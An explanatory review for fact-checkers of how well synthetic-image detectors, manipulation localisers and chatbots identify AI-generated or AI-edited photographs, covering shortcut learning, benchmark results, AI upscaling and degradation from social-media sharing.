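Like localisers, synthetic image detectors can learn the file formats of their training pictures instead of signs of forgery. This is called *shortcut learning*. Grommelt and colleagues found that six widely used collections, including GenImage and the one used to train DIRE, make this possible because most or all of their photographs are JPEGs, while their fakes are PNGs, which lose no detail.

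To test whether detectors use compression as a shortcut, researchers trained a network on GenImage's Midjourney pictures and gave it genuine photographs of faces that had never been compressed. It correctly classified 80.5% of them as real. After JPEG compression at quality 95, the figure rose to 94.8%, and at quality 60 it reached 100%. The photographs had no generator traces for compression to destroy, so the network had evidently learned to treat compression itself as a sign of authenticity. This is dangerous because most websites compress uploaded fakes.

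Detectors can also use picture size as a shortcut. Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the fakes they were trained on. When Grommelt and colleagues removed the differences in compression and size, the accuracy of two standard networks rose by more than 11 percentage points on generators they had not been trained on.

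The subject of the training images also matters. If a training set pairs holiday snapshots with generated fantasy portraits, a network can learn to recognise fantasy portraits rather than generated images. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) changed the photo collection on which they based the fakes but kept the same generator. This considerably shifted RINE's scores for DALL-E 3 images.

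In their tests, NPR's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on photographs and its accuracy on fakes, was 0.6% for DALL-E 3 and 0.4% for Adobe Firefly. It called almost every photograph fake and almost every fake real. The photographs were uncompressed, whereas most photographs in NPR's training data had once been JPEGs. If NPR had learned to treat traces of JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph, that would explain the false alarms, though the test does not prove it.

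### Matched pairs in B-Free

Guillaro and colleagues designed their detector, B-Free, to make such shortcuts useless. They started with 51,517 photographs and made six fakes from each, for a total of 309,102:

1. They gave the photograph to Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting tool with an empty mask. The model regenerated the whole picture with the same content, so the main remaining difference was the model's own traces.
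2. They used the tool to replace an object with another of the same category, such as one dog with another dog.
3. They replaced an object with one from a different category.
4. For each of these three fakes, they made a second version in which they restored the original background pixels.

They then trained a pretrained vision network called DINOv2 on the pairs. It examines crops of 504 × 504 pixels at their original scale. Guillaro and colleagues measured the effect of each step on seven generators and on pictures from three social media sites:

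| Fakes used in training | AUC | Balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures generated from descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Photographs regenerated with the same content | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| The same, plus objects replaced within their category | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| The same, plus objects from other categories | 0.990 | 95.2% |
| The same, plus resizing, added noise and similar changes | 0.993 | 96.4% |

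The first version already ranked pictures well, but the standard threshold was misplaced for unfamiliar generators. Matching the content corrected much of that. On the same pictures, the released versions of CNNDetect, DIRE, UnivFD and RINE had balanced accuracies between 50% and 65%. Training RINE, an older design, on B-Free's pictures raised its balanced accuracy from 65.0% to 83.2%. Guillaro and colleagues warn that B-Free will probably fail on future generators that work in a completely different way.

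### Results on current generators

Those scores date from 2024, and several important generators have appeared since. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou et al., November 2026) tested several detectors on 14 generators that were not in the detectors' training data. The table gives the AUC for five commercial generators and the average for all 14. FOX is the paper's own detector, based on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

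| Generator | RINE | SPAI | B-Free | FOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Adobe Firefly | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Average of 14 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

B-Free still performs well on most generators but much worse on OpenAI's two, which fits its developers' warning. RINE scores 0.29 on GPT-Image-2, which is worse than guessing. Part of the drop on the newest generators may come from the genuine photographs, because that part of the test used a different collection of them.

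Newer training data does not improve detection for every image generator. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained B-Free on a newer collection, its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.83 on GPT-Image-1.5 but fell from 1.00 to 0.82 on Firefly.

FOX's developers also used an unrelated image collection to decide when to stop training, avoiding the common mistake of relying on held-out pictures from the training collection. Every version they tried had an AUC of at least 0.99 on the held-out pictures, so those pictures couldn't show which version would work best elsewhere. Choosing the version that did best on the unrelated collection raised the AUC on five older generators from 0.95 to nearly 1.00.

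Other tests from 2026 are less encouraging. *AIGI-26* (2026) trained six detectors on images from modern generators and tested them on a separate collection. On images from Nano Banana 2, five existing designs were right 46% to 61% of the time, and the paper's new design reached only 63%. The new design reached 80% on images from GPT-Image 2. These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so they are not directly comparable with FOX's AUC.

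Gushchin and colleagues compared detectors as released with versions retrained on their own collection. Their hardest images closely match genuine photographs in subject and quality, which leaves detectors few shortcuts for telling the two apart. The table gives AUC before any processing such as compression, and its hard images come from open-source generators.

| Detector | GenImage, as released | Hard recent pictures, as released | Hard recent pictures, retrained |
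|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| UnivFD | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| RINE | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| SPAI | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

RINE's near-perfect score on GenImage did not predict how well it would do on newer images. Retraining brought all four designs to similar levels of performance, so a checker choosing a tool should give more weight to when it was last updated than to its design. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, similarly explained in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors become outdated if their training doesn't include new types of data.

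### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Many people skip specialised detectors and ask a chatbot whether an image is real. *AI's blind spot*, a November report for the news agency AFP (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), describes several cases in which chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated images. A widely shared picture appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Google's AI search mode classified it as authentic, but AFP found the man who had made it with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also classified a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as authentic, although AFP traced it to Gemini.

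Unless a chatbot reads a watermark such as SynthID, it has no record to check and has to judge a picture by its appearance, even when its own company's AI generated the picture. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six chatbot models on generated faces and found no significant advantage when the same company had made both the chatbot and the image.

Full Fact began a longer trial in February 2026. Its reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutral question about a claim before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. In nine of the 33 errors made before publication, chatbots accepted a generated or edited still picture as real. Some of the others concerned videos or written claims. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane, for example. Chatbots also made the opposite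 mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

The companies raised some fair objections. Full Fact used developer connections instead of the ordinary apps, and Google said the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. This probably mattered, since ChatGPT described a generated picture of a political rally as a car boot sale, which suggests that it never saw the picture. Full Fact also did not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Google said its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them, but by then Gemini could find Full Fact's articles.

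Chatbots also get mediocre results in tests that give them the picture directly. In *Beyond Generation*, the best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 78.8%, while the six models together caught only 50.4% of faces made with Gemini 3. Gushchin and colleagues tested 18 openly available models that accept pictures. The median AUC was 0.625 and the highest was 0.734. Two models did worse when they reasoned step by step before answering, and one fell from 0.706 to 0.613. Companies have released stronger chatbots since these models came out, so the figures may understate what the newest ones can do.

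Chatbots are better at answering questions about flaws in generated images, such as distorted bodies or wrong textures, than at judging whether an image is real. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) asked people and AI models about such flaws. Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.4% overall and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81.3%, while the human results ranged from 68.1% to 72.9%. Because a chatbot's overall verdict of "real" or "fake" deserves little weight, a checker can instead ask it to list possible flaws, or to suggest where a picture was taken, and then check each suggestion.

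### Wrong hands and garbled text

Visible flaws used to be the easiest way to recognise a generated image. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* (2025) describes a picture of a young Donald Trump on a sofa with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It looked like an old film photograph, but Epstein had no legs. Another picture supposedly showed captured Israeli soldiers. Someone had blurred their hands, presumably to hide mistakes, but had overlooked a rifle with a barrel at each end.

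Such flaws are now less common. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which covers GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, notes clear progress in rendering text and warns that detection can no longer rely on obvious errors. People who spread fakes can also generate several versions and post the best one, or crop out a bad hand. Normal hands and readable signs are therefore no evidence that a picture is genuine.

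A flaw can still be strong evidence if no camera could have produced it, as with the double-ended rifle. A hand with a missing finger is weaker evidence, because the finger may be bent out of view or the person may have lost it. Smeared lettering is weaker still, since heavy compression and a phone's automatic sharpening can distort small text in a genuine photograph. Before relying on a flaw, a checker should look for the largest available copy of the picture and see whether the flaw is still there.

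Even an impossible detail does not show that AI generated the whole picture, because someone may have used AI to enlarge a blurred photograph or replace one object in it.

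## Detecting AI edits inside a real photograph

When AI replaces one object in a photograph, the result is partly real and partly generated, so it isn't a clear case for either localisers or synthetic image detectors. Which of them might work depends on how the editing program saved the image, and a checker usually can't tell how it was saved by looking at it.

### One photograph saved in two ways

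Mareen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a person with a beard and sunglasses. The user selects an area and types "skis", and the editing program then does the following:

1. It gives the model the whole photograph, the selected area and the prompt.
2. The model adds noise and removes it again over a series of steps, steering the selected area towards skis and the rest towards the original.
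3. The model returns a complete new picture. The skis are new and everything else looks the same, but zooming in reveals small changes in the teeth, sunglasses and beard.
4. The program either pastes the selected area back into the original photograph or saves the model's picture as it is.

Pasting produces a spliced edit, in which the beard again consists of the camera's pixels, with their original noise and compression history, while the skis have only the model's traces. Photoshop also blends the two regions over a border a few pixels wide. This hides the seam from viewers, but the traces on either side still differ.

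When someone saves the model's picture, the result is a fully regenerated edit. The beard and the skis now come from the same model, so no border separates original from new pixels. Mareen and colleagues measured how much the pixels outside the selected area changed. Their averages correspond to roughly 6 brightness levels out of 255 for two models in the FLUX.1 family and 11 for Stable Diffusion 2. The camera's fixed noise pattern is about 1 level in a pixel of medium brightness, so changes of this size easily obscure it.

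A synthetic image detector has the opposite problem, because a spliced edit may contain very few generated pixels. *NeXT-IMDL* (2025), a test of 11 detectors on edits from 32 tools, calls this "signal drowning". Suppose a detector divides a picture into 40 patches and averages their scores. If 39 genuine patches score 0.1 and the edited one scores 0.9, the average is 0.12, while an untouched photograph would score 0.10.

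### Localisers on spliced and regenerated edits

Mareen and colleagues took their 3,124 photographs from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and edited them with Adobe Firefly, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and three FLUX.1 models. Usually the model replaced an object with another of the same kind, such as one cat with another. The researchers selected each object once by its outline and once with a rectangle, and made three versions of each edit. For a further test, they had the models refill a randomly placed rectangle without a prompt.

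This produced 271,788 edits in 19 subsets. Two combinations are missing because Firefly makes only spliced edits and Stable Diffusion XL discolours the whole picture, which would make a pasted area obvious. The table gives the average F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

| Localiser | Spliced, object | Spliced, random area | Regenerated, object | Regenerated, random area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
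| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| ManTra-Net | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| TruFor, retrained | Not tested | Not tested | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MMFusion, retrained | Not tested | Not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Even TruFor's score of 0.22 on regenerated objects may overstate how well it detects edits. The score drops to 0.08 when the edit is in a random place, so part of the 0.22 probably comes from marking prominent objects, which are often the edited ones in this test.

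The high scores on spliced edits apply to files not compressed since the edit. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *TGIF*, an earlier version of the same test, saved spliced Stable Diffusion 2 edits as JPEGs at quality 80. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.05 and TruFor's from 0.83 to 0.32.

### Retraining and object bias

Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor and MMFusion on regenerated edits from all five models that produce them. TruFor's average F1 on such edits rose from 0.14 to 0.75, which shows that full regeneration leaves some difference between the edited area and the rest of the image. Like most published F1 scores, these exclude genuine photographs.

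The improvement depends heavily on training with edits from the same generator. When TruFor was trained only on FLUX.1 edits of objects, its IoU was 0.70 to 0.83 on new edits of the same kind, but 0.14 on Stable Diffusion XL edits and 0.07 on Stable Diffusion 2 edits. After training on random areas refilled by Stable Diffusion XL, it scored 0.73 on new edits of that kind and no more than 0.02 on edits from any other generator. A checker who doesn't know which generator made an edit can't rely on a retrained localiser to find it.

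Retraining can also teach a network to detect objects instead of edits. One version of TruFor was trained only on object edits made by Stable Diffusion 2. It correctly marked a regenerated tennis racket, although its training included no edited rackets. Mareen and colleagues then used Stable Diffusion 2 to refill a random rectangle in the background of the same photograph, which visibly changed a sign. The network missed the sign and marked the racket, which was not the target of this edit.

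The averages show the same bias. When trained only on object edits, MMFusion had an IoU of 0.55 on objects but 0.42 on random areas. Adding random areas to the training raised the scores to 0.62 on objects and 0.70 on random areas, so the extra variety helped even with objects.

The evidence for object bias in the original networks is weaker. On spliced edits by FLUX.1 dev, TruFor's F1 fell from 0.73 on objects to 0.58 on random areas, while CAT-Net's rose from 0.87 to 0.92. When Stable Diffusion 2 made the edits, TruFor did slightly better on random areas than on objects. The random edits also differed in size and had no prompt, so the lack of an object may not fully explain TruFor's drop on the FLUX.1 dev edits.

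Localisers did slightly better on edits that looked better. Mareen and colleagues compared F1 with automatic ratings of visual quality and found weak to moderate positive correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4, so an edit that looks flawless may still be worth testing. They could not explain why the retrained networks found FLUX.1 edits much more easily than Stable Diffusion 2 edits.

### Whole-image scores for regenerated edits

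Synthetic image detectors do much better on regenerated edits, at least those from older generators. B-Free was almost perfect on edits made with Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, probably helped by having trained on fakes from the closely related Stable Diffusion 2.1. It did worse on FLUX.1 edits, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 for replaced objects and 0.77 to 0.82 for random areas.

Other detectors showed the same pattern as B-Free. Of the 17 that Mareen and colleagues tested, 11 had an AUC above 0.8 on at least one of the two older models, but only four stayed above 0.8 on every FLUX.1 subset. PatchCraft, trained on images from a single GAN, did best on FLUX.1, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95.

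A high score from any of these detectors doesn't show how much of a picture was edited. The picture could be entirely generated, or it could be a real photograph with one new object. It could even be a photograph whose content hasn't changed, since Mareen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which harmless processing with a generative model triggered such detectors.

### The effect of AI upscaling

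AI upscaling is one such harmless process. Many people use it just to make a small or old picture look sharper. The software predicts the missing fine detail, and in doing so replaces the noise and compression traces that localisers need.

Mareen and colleagues tested this with Real-ESRGAN, a popular free upscaler. They enlarged each picture to four times its width and height, then shrank it back to its original size. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary resizing.

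On spliced edits of objects, ordinary resizing lowered CAT-Net's F1 from 0.87 to 0.73, while AI upscaling lowered it to 0.07 and lowered TruFor's from 0.78 to 0.22. AI upscaling makes a spliced edit much like a fully regenerated one for a localiser, because a network has rewritten every pixel.

The effect on synthetic image detectors varied. On regenerated edits, B-Free's AUC fell only from 0.92 to 0.84, but PatchCraft's fell from 0.95 to 0.48, no better than guessing. PatchCraft's lead on unprocessed FLUX.1 edits is therefore a poor reason to prefer it for pictures with an unknown history. If a suspicious picture looks unnaturally sharp for its age or source, a checker should look for a smaller, rougher copy from before the upscaling.

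### Edits made by text instruction

The edits described so far all began with a selected area. Wu and colleagues tested localisers on their 231,000 instruction edits, made with Qwen-Image-Edit, Flux-Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL. The edits added an object, replaced one or changed its appearance.

After training on edits from all four programs, the best network, SegFormer, had a pixel F1 of 0.87. SegFormer is an ordinary tool for outlining objects and has no forensic parts, yet it beat several specialised localisers. Wu and colleagues conclude that localisers need to understand a picture's content as well as its fine traces.

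The way they made the reference masks suggests another explanation. Because an editing instruction doesn't come with a mask, they had ChatGPT name the edited object and a segmentation program called SAM 3 outline it. The reference mask is always the outline of an object, so a network that is good at outlining objects has an advantage if it can guess which one was edited. The mask also leaves out unintended changes elsewhere, so a localiser that correctly marked a changed face in the background would lose points.

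Wu and colleagues compared edited areas with their backgrounds in pictures from Qwen-Image-Edit, to show that the edits are detectable. The edited areas were darker and less colourful. But objects often differ from their backgrounds in untouched photographs too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing. Comparing the edited objects with similar objects in genuine photographs would be more informative.

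JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced SegFormer's F1 only from 0.87 to 0.83. CAT-Net's sharp drop in performance after mild compression shows how easily compression can damage fine traces, so SegFormer probably relies mostly on larger features, such as the shapes of objects. All the localisers did substantially worse on edits made by programs that weren't in their training data, and BAGEL was the hardest to generalise to. These results don't justify trusting a localiser's heat map when the image was edited with an unfamiliar instruction-based program.

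### Unfamiliar tools, subjects and sizes

*NeXT-IMDL* examines this kind of failure more systematically. It contains 558,269 edits made with 32 tools, including Photoshop, the photo app Meitu, Gemini and GPT-Image-1. Each of its five tests changes one thing between training and testing: the tool, the type of edit, the subject, the size of the edited area, or the move from research software to commercial products.

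MaskCLIP, a localiser designed for AI edits, usually did best. It combines CLIP with a second pretrained network that is good at fine detail. The table shows one of its F1 scores from each test.

| Training pictures | Familiar test pictures | Unfamiliar test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Edits without a prompt by two tools | 0.29 and 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.08 on three other tools |
| Added objects | 0.75 | 0.03 on removed objects |
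| Edits to people | 0.50 | 0.16 on animals, 0.15 on objects |
| Edits in one size band | 0.72 | 0.11 on the band at the other end of the scale |
| Edits by research software | Not applicable | 0.57 on Meitu, 0.24 on Photoshop |

The drop was sometimes smaller. When MaskCLIP was trained on edits to objects, it scored 0.43 on objects and about 0.3 on people and animals.

The second row is a particular concern for news photographs, where removing a person or a weapon can change the meaning. A localiser trained to find added objects may return a blank map for a removal. *NeXT-IMDL* recommends prioritising removals in training, because the network then has to learn the traces of the filling process instead of the look of a new object. Training on removals and testing on additions worked better than the reverse, with MaskCLIP averaging 0.28. But MaskCLIP averaged 0.43 on additions after training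 on replacements, so a mixture of edit types seems safer than relying on removals.

TruFor scored 0.02 on Photoshop edits in *NeXT-IMDL* but 0.79 in the test by Mareen and colleagues, so a single score for TruFor on Photoshop edits would be misleading. *NeXT-IMDL* retrained TruFor on its own collection, while Mareen and colleagues used the released version. The two tests also used different pictures and probably different versions of Photoshop's tool.

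The five whole-image detectors in *NeXT-IMDL* also struggled, which the paper attributes to signal drowning. That explanation is convincing for small spliced edits, but it doesn't explain all the results. After training on added objects, NPR had an accuracy of 0.92 on a tool called Blended Latent Diffusion but only 0.47 on two others. If genuine pixels always drowned out the edit, NPR should have failed on the first tool too. Unfamiliar traces are probably part of the problem, but *NeXT-IMDL* doesn't separate spliced edits from regenerated ones, so it can't show how much each cause contributes.

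*COCO-Inpaint* (Yan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on a different collection of 258,266 edits made by six generators. The localiser IML-ViT had a pixel F1 of 0.91 when trained on all six generators, but averaged 0.23 when trained on one at a time and tested on all six. That average includes the generator it was trained on, where it scored about 0.87, so it must have averaged only about 0.1 on the other five.

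Yan and colleagues also varied the shape of the edited area. Even after training on every shape, IML-ViT scored 0.91 on object outlines but 0.81 on random polygons. Training on random rectangles gave the best average across all four shapes, 0.80, compared with 0.73 for training on object outlines. These results agree with the tennis racket example, so a checker should be especially wary of a blank map when the suspected edit is in a patch of background.

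### Choosing detectors when the edit type is unknown

A checker who doesn't know how someone edited a picture should run a localiser and a synthetic image detector on the largest, least processed copy, then read the two scores separately. Averaging them would hide useful evidence. A spliced edit is expected to score high on the localiser and low on the detector, but if those scores are 0.9 and 0.1, their average of 0.5 looks inconclusive.

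| Heat map | Whole-image score | Likely explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact mark | Low | Ordinary splicing or a spliced AI edit | Check the marked area with a tool that uses different traces |
| Blank | High | A fully regenerated edit, an entirely generated image, or a real photograph after AI enhancement | Look for an earlier copy to see what changed |
| Compact mark | High | A large spliced edit, or a regenerated picture that someone edited again | Check the marked area and look for an earlier copy |
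| Blank | Low | A genuine photograph, an unfamiliar editing tool, or lost traces | Draw no conclusion from the detectors |

Any of the first three rows can also be a false alarm. Using two tools makes this more likely if the checker treats a positive result from either one as suspicious. If each tool wrongly flags 5% of genuine photographs and their errors are independent, at least one will flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of them. Setting each tool's threshold for a 2.5% false-positive rate keeps the combined rate at or below 5%, whether or not the errors are independent, but misses more edits.

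CAT-Net is a good first choice of localiser if the file seems to have its original compression history, and TruFor can provide a second result to compare. The synthetic image detector should be recently updated. A localiser retrained on regenerated edits is worth adding if there is reason to suspect a particular generator and it was trained on that generator's edits.

When the map is blank but the score is high, the best way to find the edit is to compare the picture with an earlier copy, though the comparison needs a different standard than for an ordinary splice. Resaving a file may change a pixel by 2 brightness levels, whereas full regeneration typically changes even areas outside the edit by about 6 to 11, and Stable Diffusion XL's discolouration changes them by about 30. After subtracting one copy from the other, a checker should therefore expect differences everywhere and look for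 an area where they are much larger than elsewhere.

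## How detectors perform on images that have circulated online

The largest, least processed copy of a picture is often hard to find. By the time a picture reaches a fact-checker, it has usually passed through several phones, apps and websites, any of which may have shrunk it, recompressed it or put text over it. Detectors can fail because of this degradation, but they can also fail because the picture comes from a generator missing from their training data or shows a subject unlike the training photographs. A better copy helps only with degradation.

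### From the camera to the checker

Some phone cameras now use generative AI for digital zoom and night photographs. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) warns that this can invent detail. In one of its examples, a QR code in a dark scene became unreadable after the enhancement. A photograph processed this way may contain traces of an AI generator even though nobody edited it.

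Most social networks convert, resize, filter and recompress uploads, according to *DF-Net* (2025). For *TrueFake* (2025), Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato sent 60,000 pictures through Facebook, X and Telegram and compared the results with the originals. Facebook reduced wider pictures to 720 pixels across and X to 1,200, while Telegram limited the height to 800. The JPEG quality was 85 on Telegram, 87 on X and between 61 and 92 on Facebook. These settings change often, and the apps may process pictures differently from the APIs used in the test.

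At those settings, Facebook reduces a phone photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels to 720 × 540, about 3% of the original pixel count. A pasted face 200 pixels wide shrinks to 36. Each new JPEG block covers an area that was about 44 × 44 pixels in the original, so the original grid of 8 × 8 blocks is lost.

| Step | Effect on the file | Evidence it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| AI zoom or night mode | Replaces recorded detail with predicted detail | Sensor noise and colour-filter pattern |
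| Social network or messaging app | Shrinks and recompresses the picture | Sensor noise, JPEG history, resampling and fine generator traces |
| Screenshot | Redraws the picture at screen size in a new file | Metadata, JPEG history and, after shrinking, fine detail |
| Crop | Removes part of the scene | The unaltered surroundings that a localiser needs for comparison |
| Text or a logo on top | Covers pixels and adds sharp new edges | Anything underneath; a localiser may also mark the text itself |
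| Photograph of a screen or print | Records the picture with a second camera | Most of the original's pixel traces, which the second camera's own traces replace |

### Measured losses from sharing

Dell'Anna and colleagues isolated the effect of sharing by training six detectors on unshared pictures and testing them on both unshared and shared ones. NPR, which compares neighbouring pixels, caught every unshared fake from Stable Diffusion XL, a generator in its training data. It caught 62% of the generator's fakes shared on X, 32% on Telegram and 21% on Facebook. A CLIP-based detector whose training included JPEG compression still caught at least 98% on all three platforms.

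X left images of up to 768 × 768 pixels unchanged, so they serve as a control. The NPR detector identified 43% of the small Stable Diffusion 1.5 images both before and after they were shared on X, but only 8% after Facebook processed them.

Sharing can also cause false alarms. After Facebook processed the images, a detector called MISLNet caught 80% of those made by Stable Diffusion 3, up from 32%, but it also wrongly flagged 57% of the genuine photographs in one collection, up from 3%. Its scores had shifted towards "fake" for both kinds of picture.

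Localisers also do worse on images that have circulated online, though how much worse depends on the app and the forgery. *CBDiff* (2025) reports that CAT-Net had an F1 of 0.63 on CASIA v1 forgeries sent through Facebook, but only 0.14 on those sent through WeChat. On the Columbia splices, it scored 0.92 for Facebook and 0.85 for WeChat. In a similar comparison, *SDiFL* (2025) found that every localiser it tested did worse on pictures from social networks.

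Many viral pictures have been uploaded more than once. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 photographs and 10,000 generated images through two to six rounds of sharing on services such as WhatsApp, Facebook and Telegram. Separately, they scanned or photographed printed copies, or photographed the pictures shown on a screen or projector. The table shows the percentage of fakes caught by six of the 27 detectors and chatbot models they tested.

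| Detector | Original files | After repeated sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| UnivFD | 64.8 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 79.4 | 69.2 |

Of the 17 specialised detectors, SAFE caught the most fakes among the original files and the fewest after sharing, so a high score on original files doesn't reliably predict performance on shared ones. AIDE held up best overall, but it wrongly flagged 21% of the original photographs. Most of these detectors had trained on part of the same collection, which probably helped them.

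Detectors built on newer general-purpose vision models seem more robust. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of one such model, MetaCLIP 2, and it was about 72% accurate on both the shared and the re-photographed pictures.

People also have trouble with shared pictures. In a test by Li and colleagues with 192 participants, those who viewed subjects such as war and disasters recognised 46% of the generated images in their original form, but only 23% after the images had been shared. Brief practice with a few examples raised recognition of the shared images to 42%.

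### Unfamiliar generators

A detector can miss fake images that sharing has not degraded if they come from a generator it was not trained on. One of the networks in *TrueFake* caught all unshared images from StyleGAN2, which was in its training data, but none from StyleGAN3, which was not. The CLIP-based detector caught 96% of the same StyleGAN3 images.

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected pictures from X posts to which users had attached corrections, known as Community Notes. They found that detectors became steadily worse at separating generated images from authentic ones as generators developed. Because all the pictures came from one platform, newer generators are the most likely cause, although X may also have changed how it processes images.

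### Unfamiliar subjects and photo sources

Many localisers are trained on everyday snapshots, while fact-checkers often deal with news photographs. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUDITS, a collection of 530,640 images designed to measure the effect of this mismatch separately from that of unfamiliar editing tools. The images are based on everyday photographs from MS-COCO and news photographs from USA Today, the Washington Post, the BBC and the Guardian. The researchers edited the photographs with 11 AI methods and kept some of the methods out of the training data.

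The table gives the AUC for two localisers trained on the everyday photographs. Here, AUC measures how well each localiser ranks altered pixels above unaltered ones.

| Test pictures | MMFusion | EVP |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, familiar tools | 0.967 | 0.859 |
| News photographs, familiar tools | 0.886 | 0.744 |
| Everyday photographs, unfamiliar tools | 0.644 | 0.767 |
| News photographs, unfamiliar tools | 0.565 | 0.635 |

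MMFusion's performance fell much more with an unfamiliar editing tool than with the switch to news photographs, while EVP's fell slightly more with the switch to news. Nichols and colleagues suspect that localisers partly learn to treat any change in the source of the photographs as a sign of editing. However, the two sources differed in more than subject matter, since the edits to news photographs were larger on average and the news sites may have processed their pictures differently. Several training methods designed for unfamiliar data did not consistently improve performance.

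After training on news photographs, EVP detected edits in news pictures about equally well whether people found the edits unrealistic (AUC 0.809) or realistic (AUC 0.807).

The accuracy of synthetic image detectors also depends on where the genuine photographs come from. *Deepfakes* (2025) found that most detectors did much worse on raw iPhone photographs than in standard tests, but did well on shrunken, compressed photographs from the web. A detector trained on web pictures can therefore wrongly flag an original file from a witness's phone, even though the original is better evidence than a web copy.

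### Tests on pictures from real circulation

Viral images can combine all of these difficulties. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible AI fakes in 2024, on social media or through the detection site TrueMedia.org. All showed realistic faces. UnivFD, NPR and a third open detector had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.56, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 on the test sets from their original papers. The best commercial detector had an AUC of 0.90 and caught 71% of the fakes.

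Chandra and colleagues also looked for features that made images harder to classify. Detectors were 9% less accurate on images with overlaid text, even after further training on part of the collection. But only about 5% of the misclassified images had such text, so overlaid text accounts for few of the errors.

Later detectors did much better on this collection. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) raised the accuracy of UnivFD's simple design from 63% to 81% by adjusting its settings. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (July 2026) reported an AUC of 0.915 and a balanced accuracy of 86.9% for a newer system. These are good results on fakes from 2024, but they don't show how well these systems detect fakes from current generators.

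A test from October 2026 is less encouraging. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They found the fakes through news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, without using a detector to select them.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
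|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| B-Free, the best of the ten | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| Average of eight general-purpose AI models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the eight | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

The general-purpose models did better here than in the older chatbot tests described earlier, but even the best missed 40% of the fakes. They may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training data could include published fact-checks of the same pictures. The false-positive rates may also be too low, because all the genuine photographs were ordinary files from websites, none embedded in a post, and 59% came from two broadcasters' sites. Reposted phone snapshots could be harder to classify correctly.

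For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues compared the whole social media post with a crop of the picture alone. Cropping raised the share of fakes that visual detectors caught by an average of 5 percentage points, but lowered the share that general-purpose models caught by 12.8 points. The general-purpose models' share fell by 44.8 points when the crop removed both an AI label or watermark and text about the claim, and rose by 1.1 points when it removed neither. These models had evidently been relying on the labels and captions. A checker should read these too, then give a visual detector only the picture.

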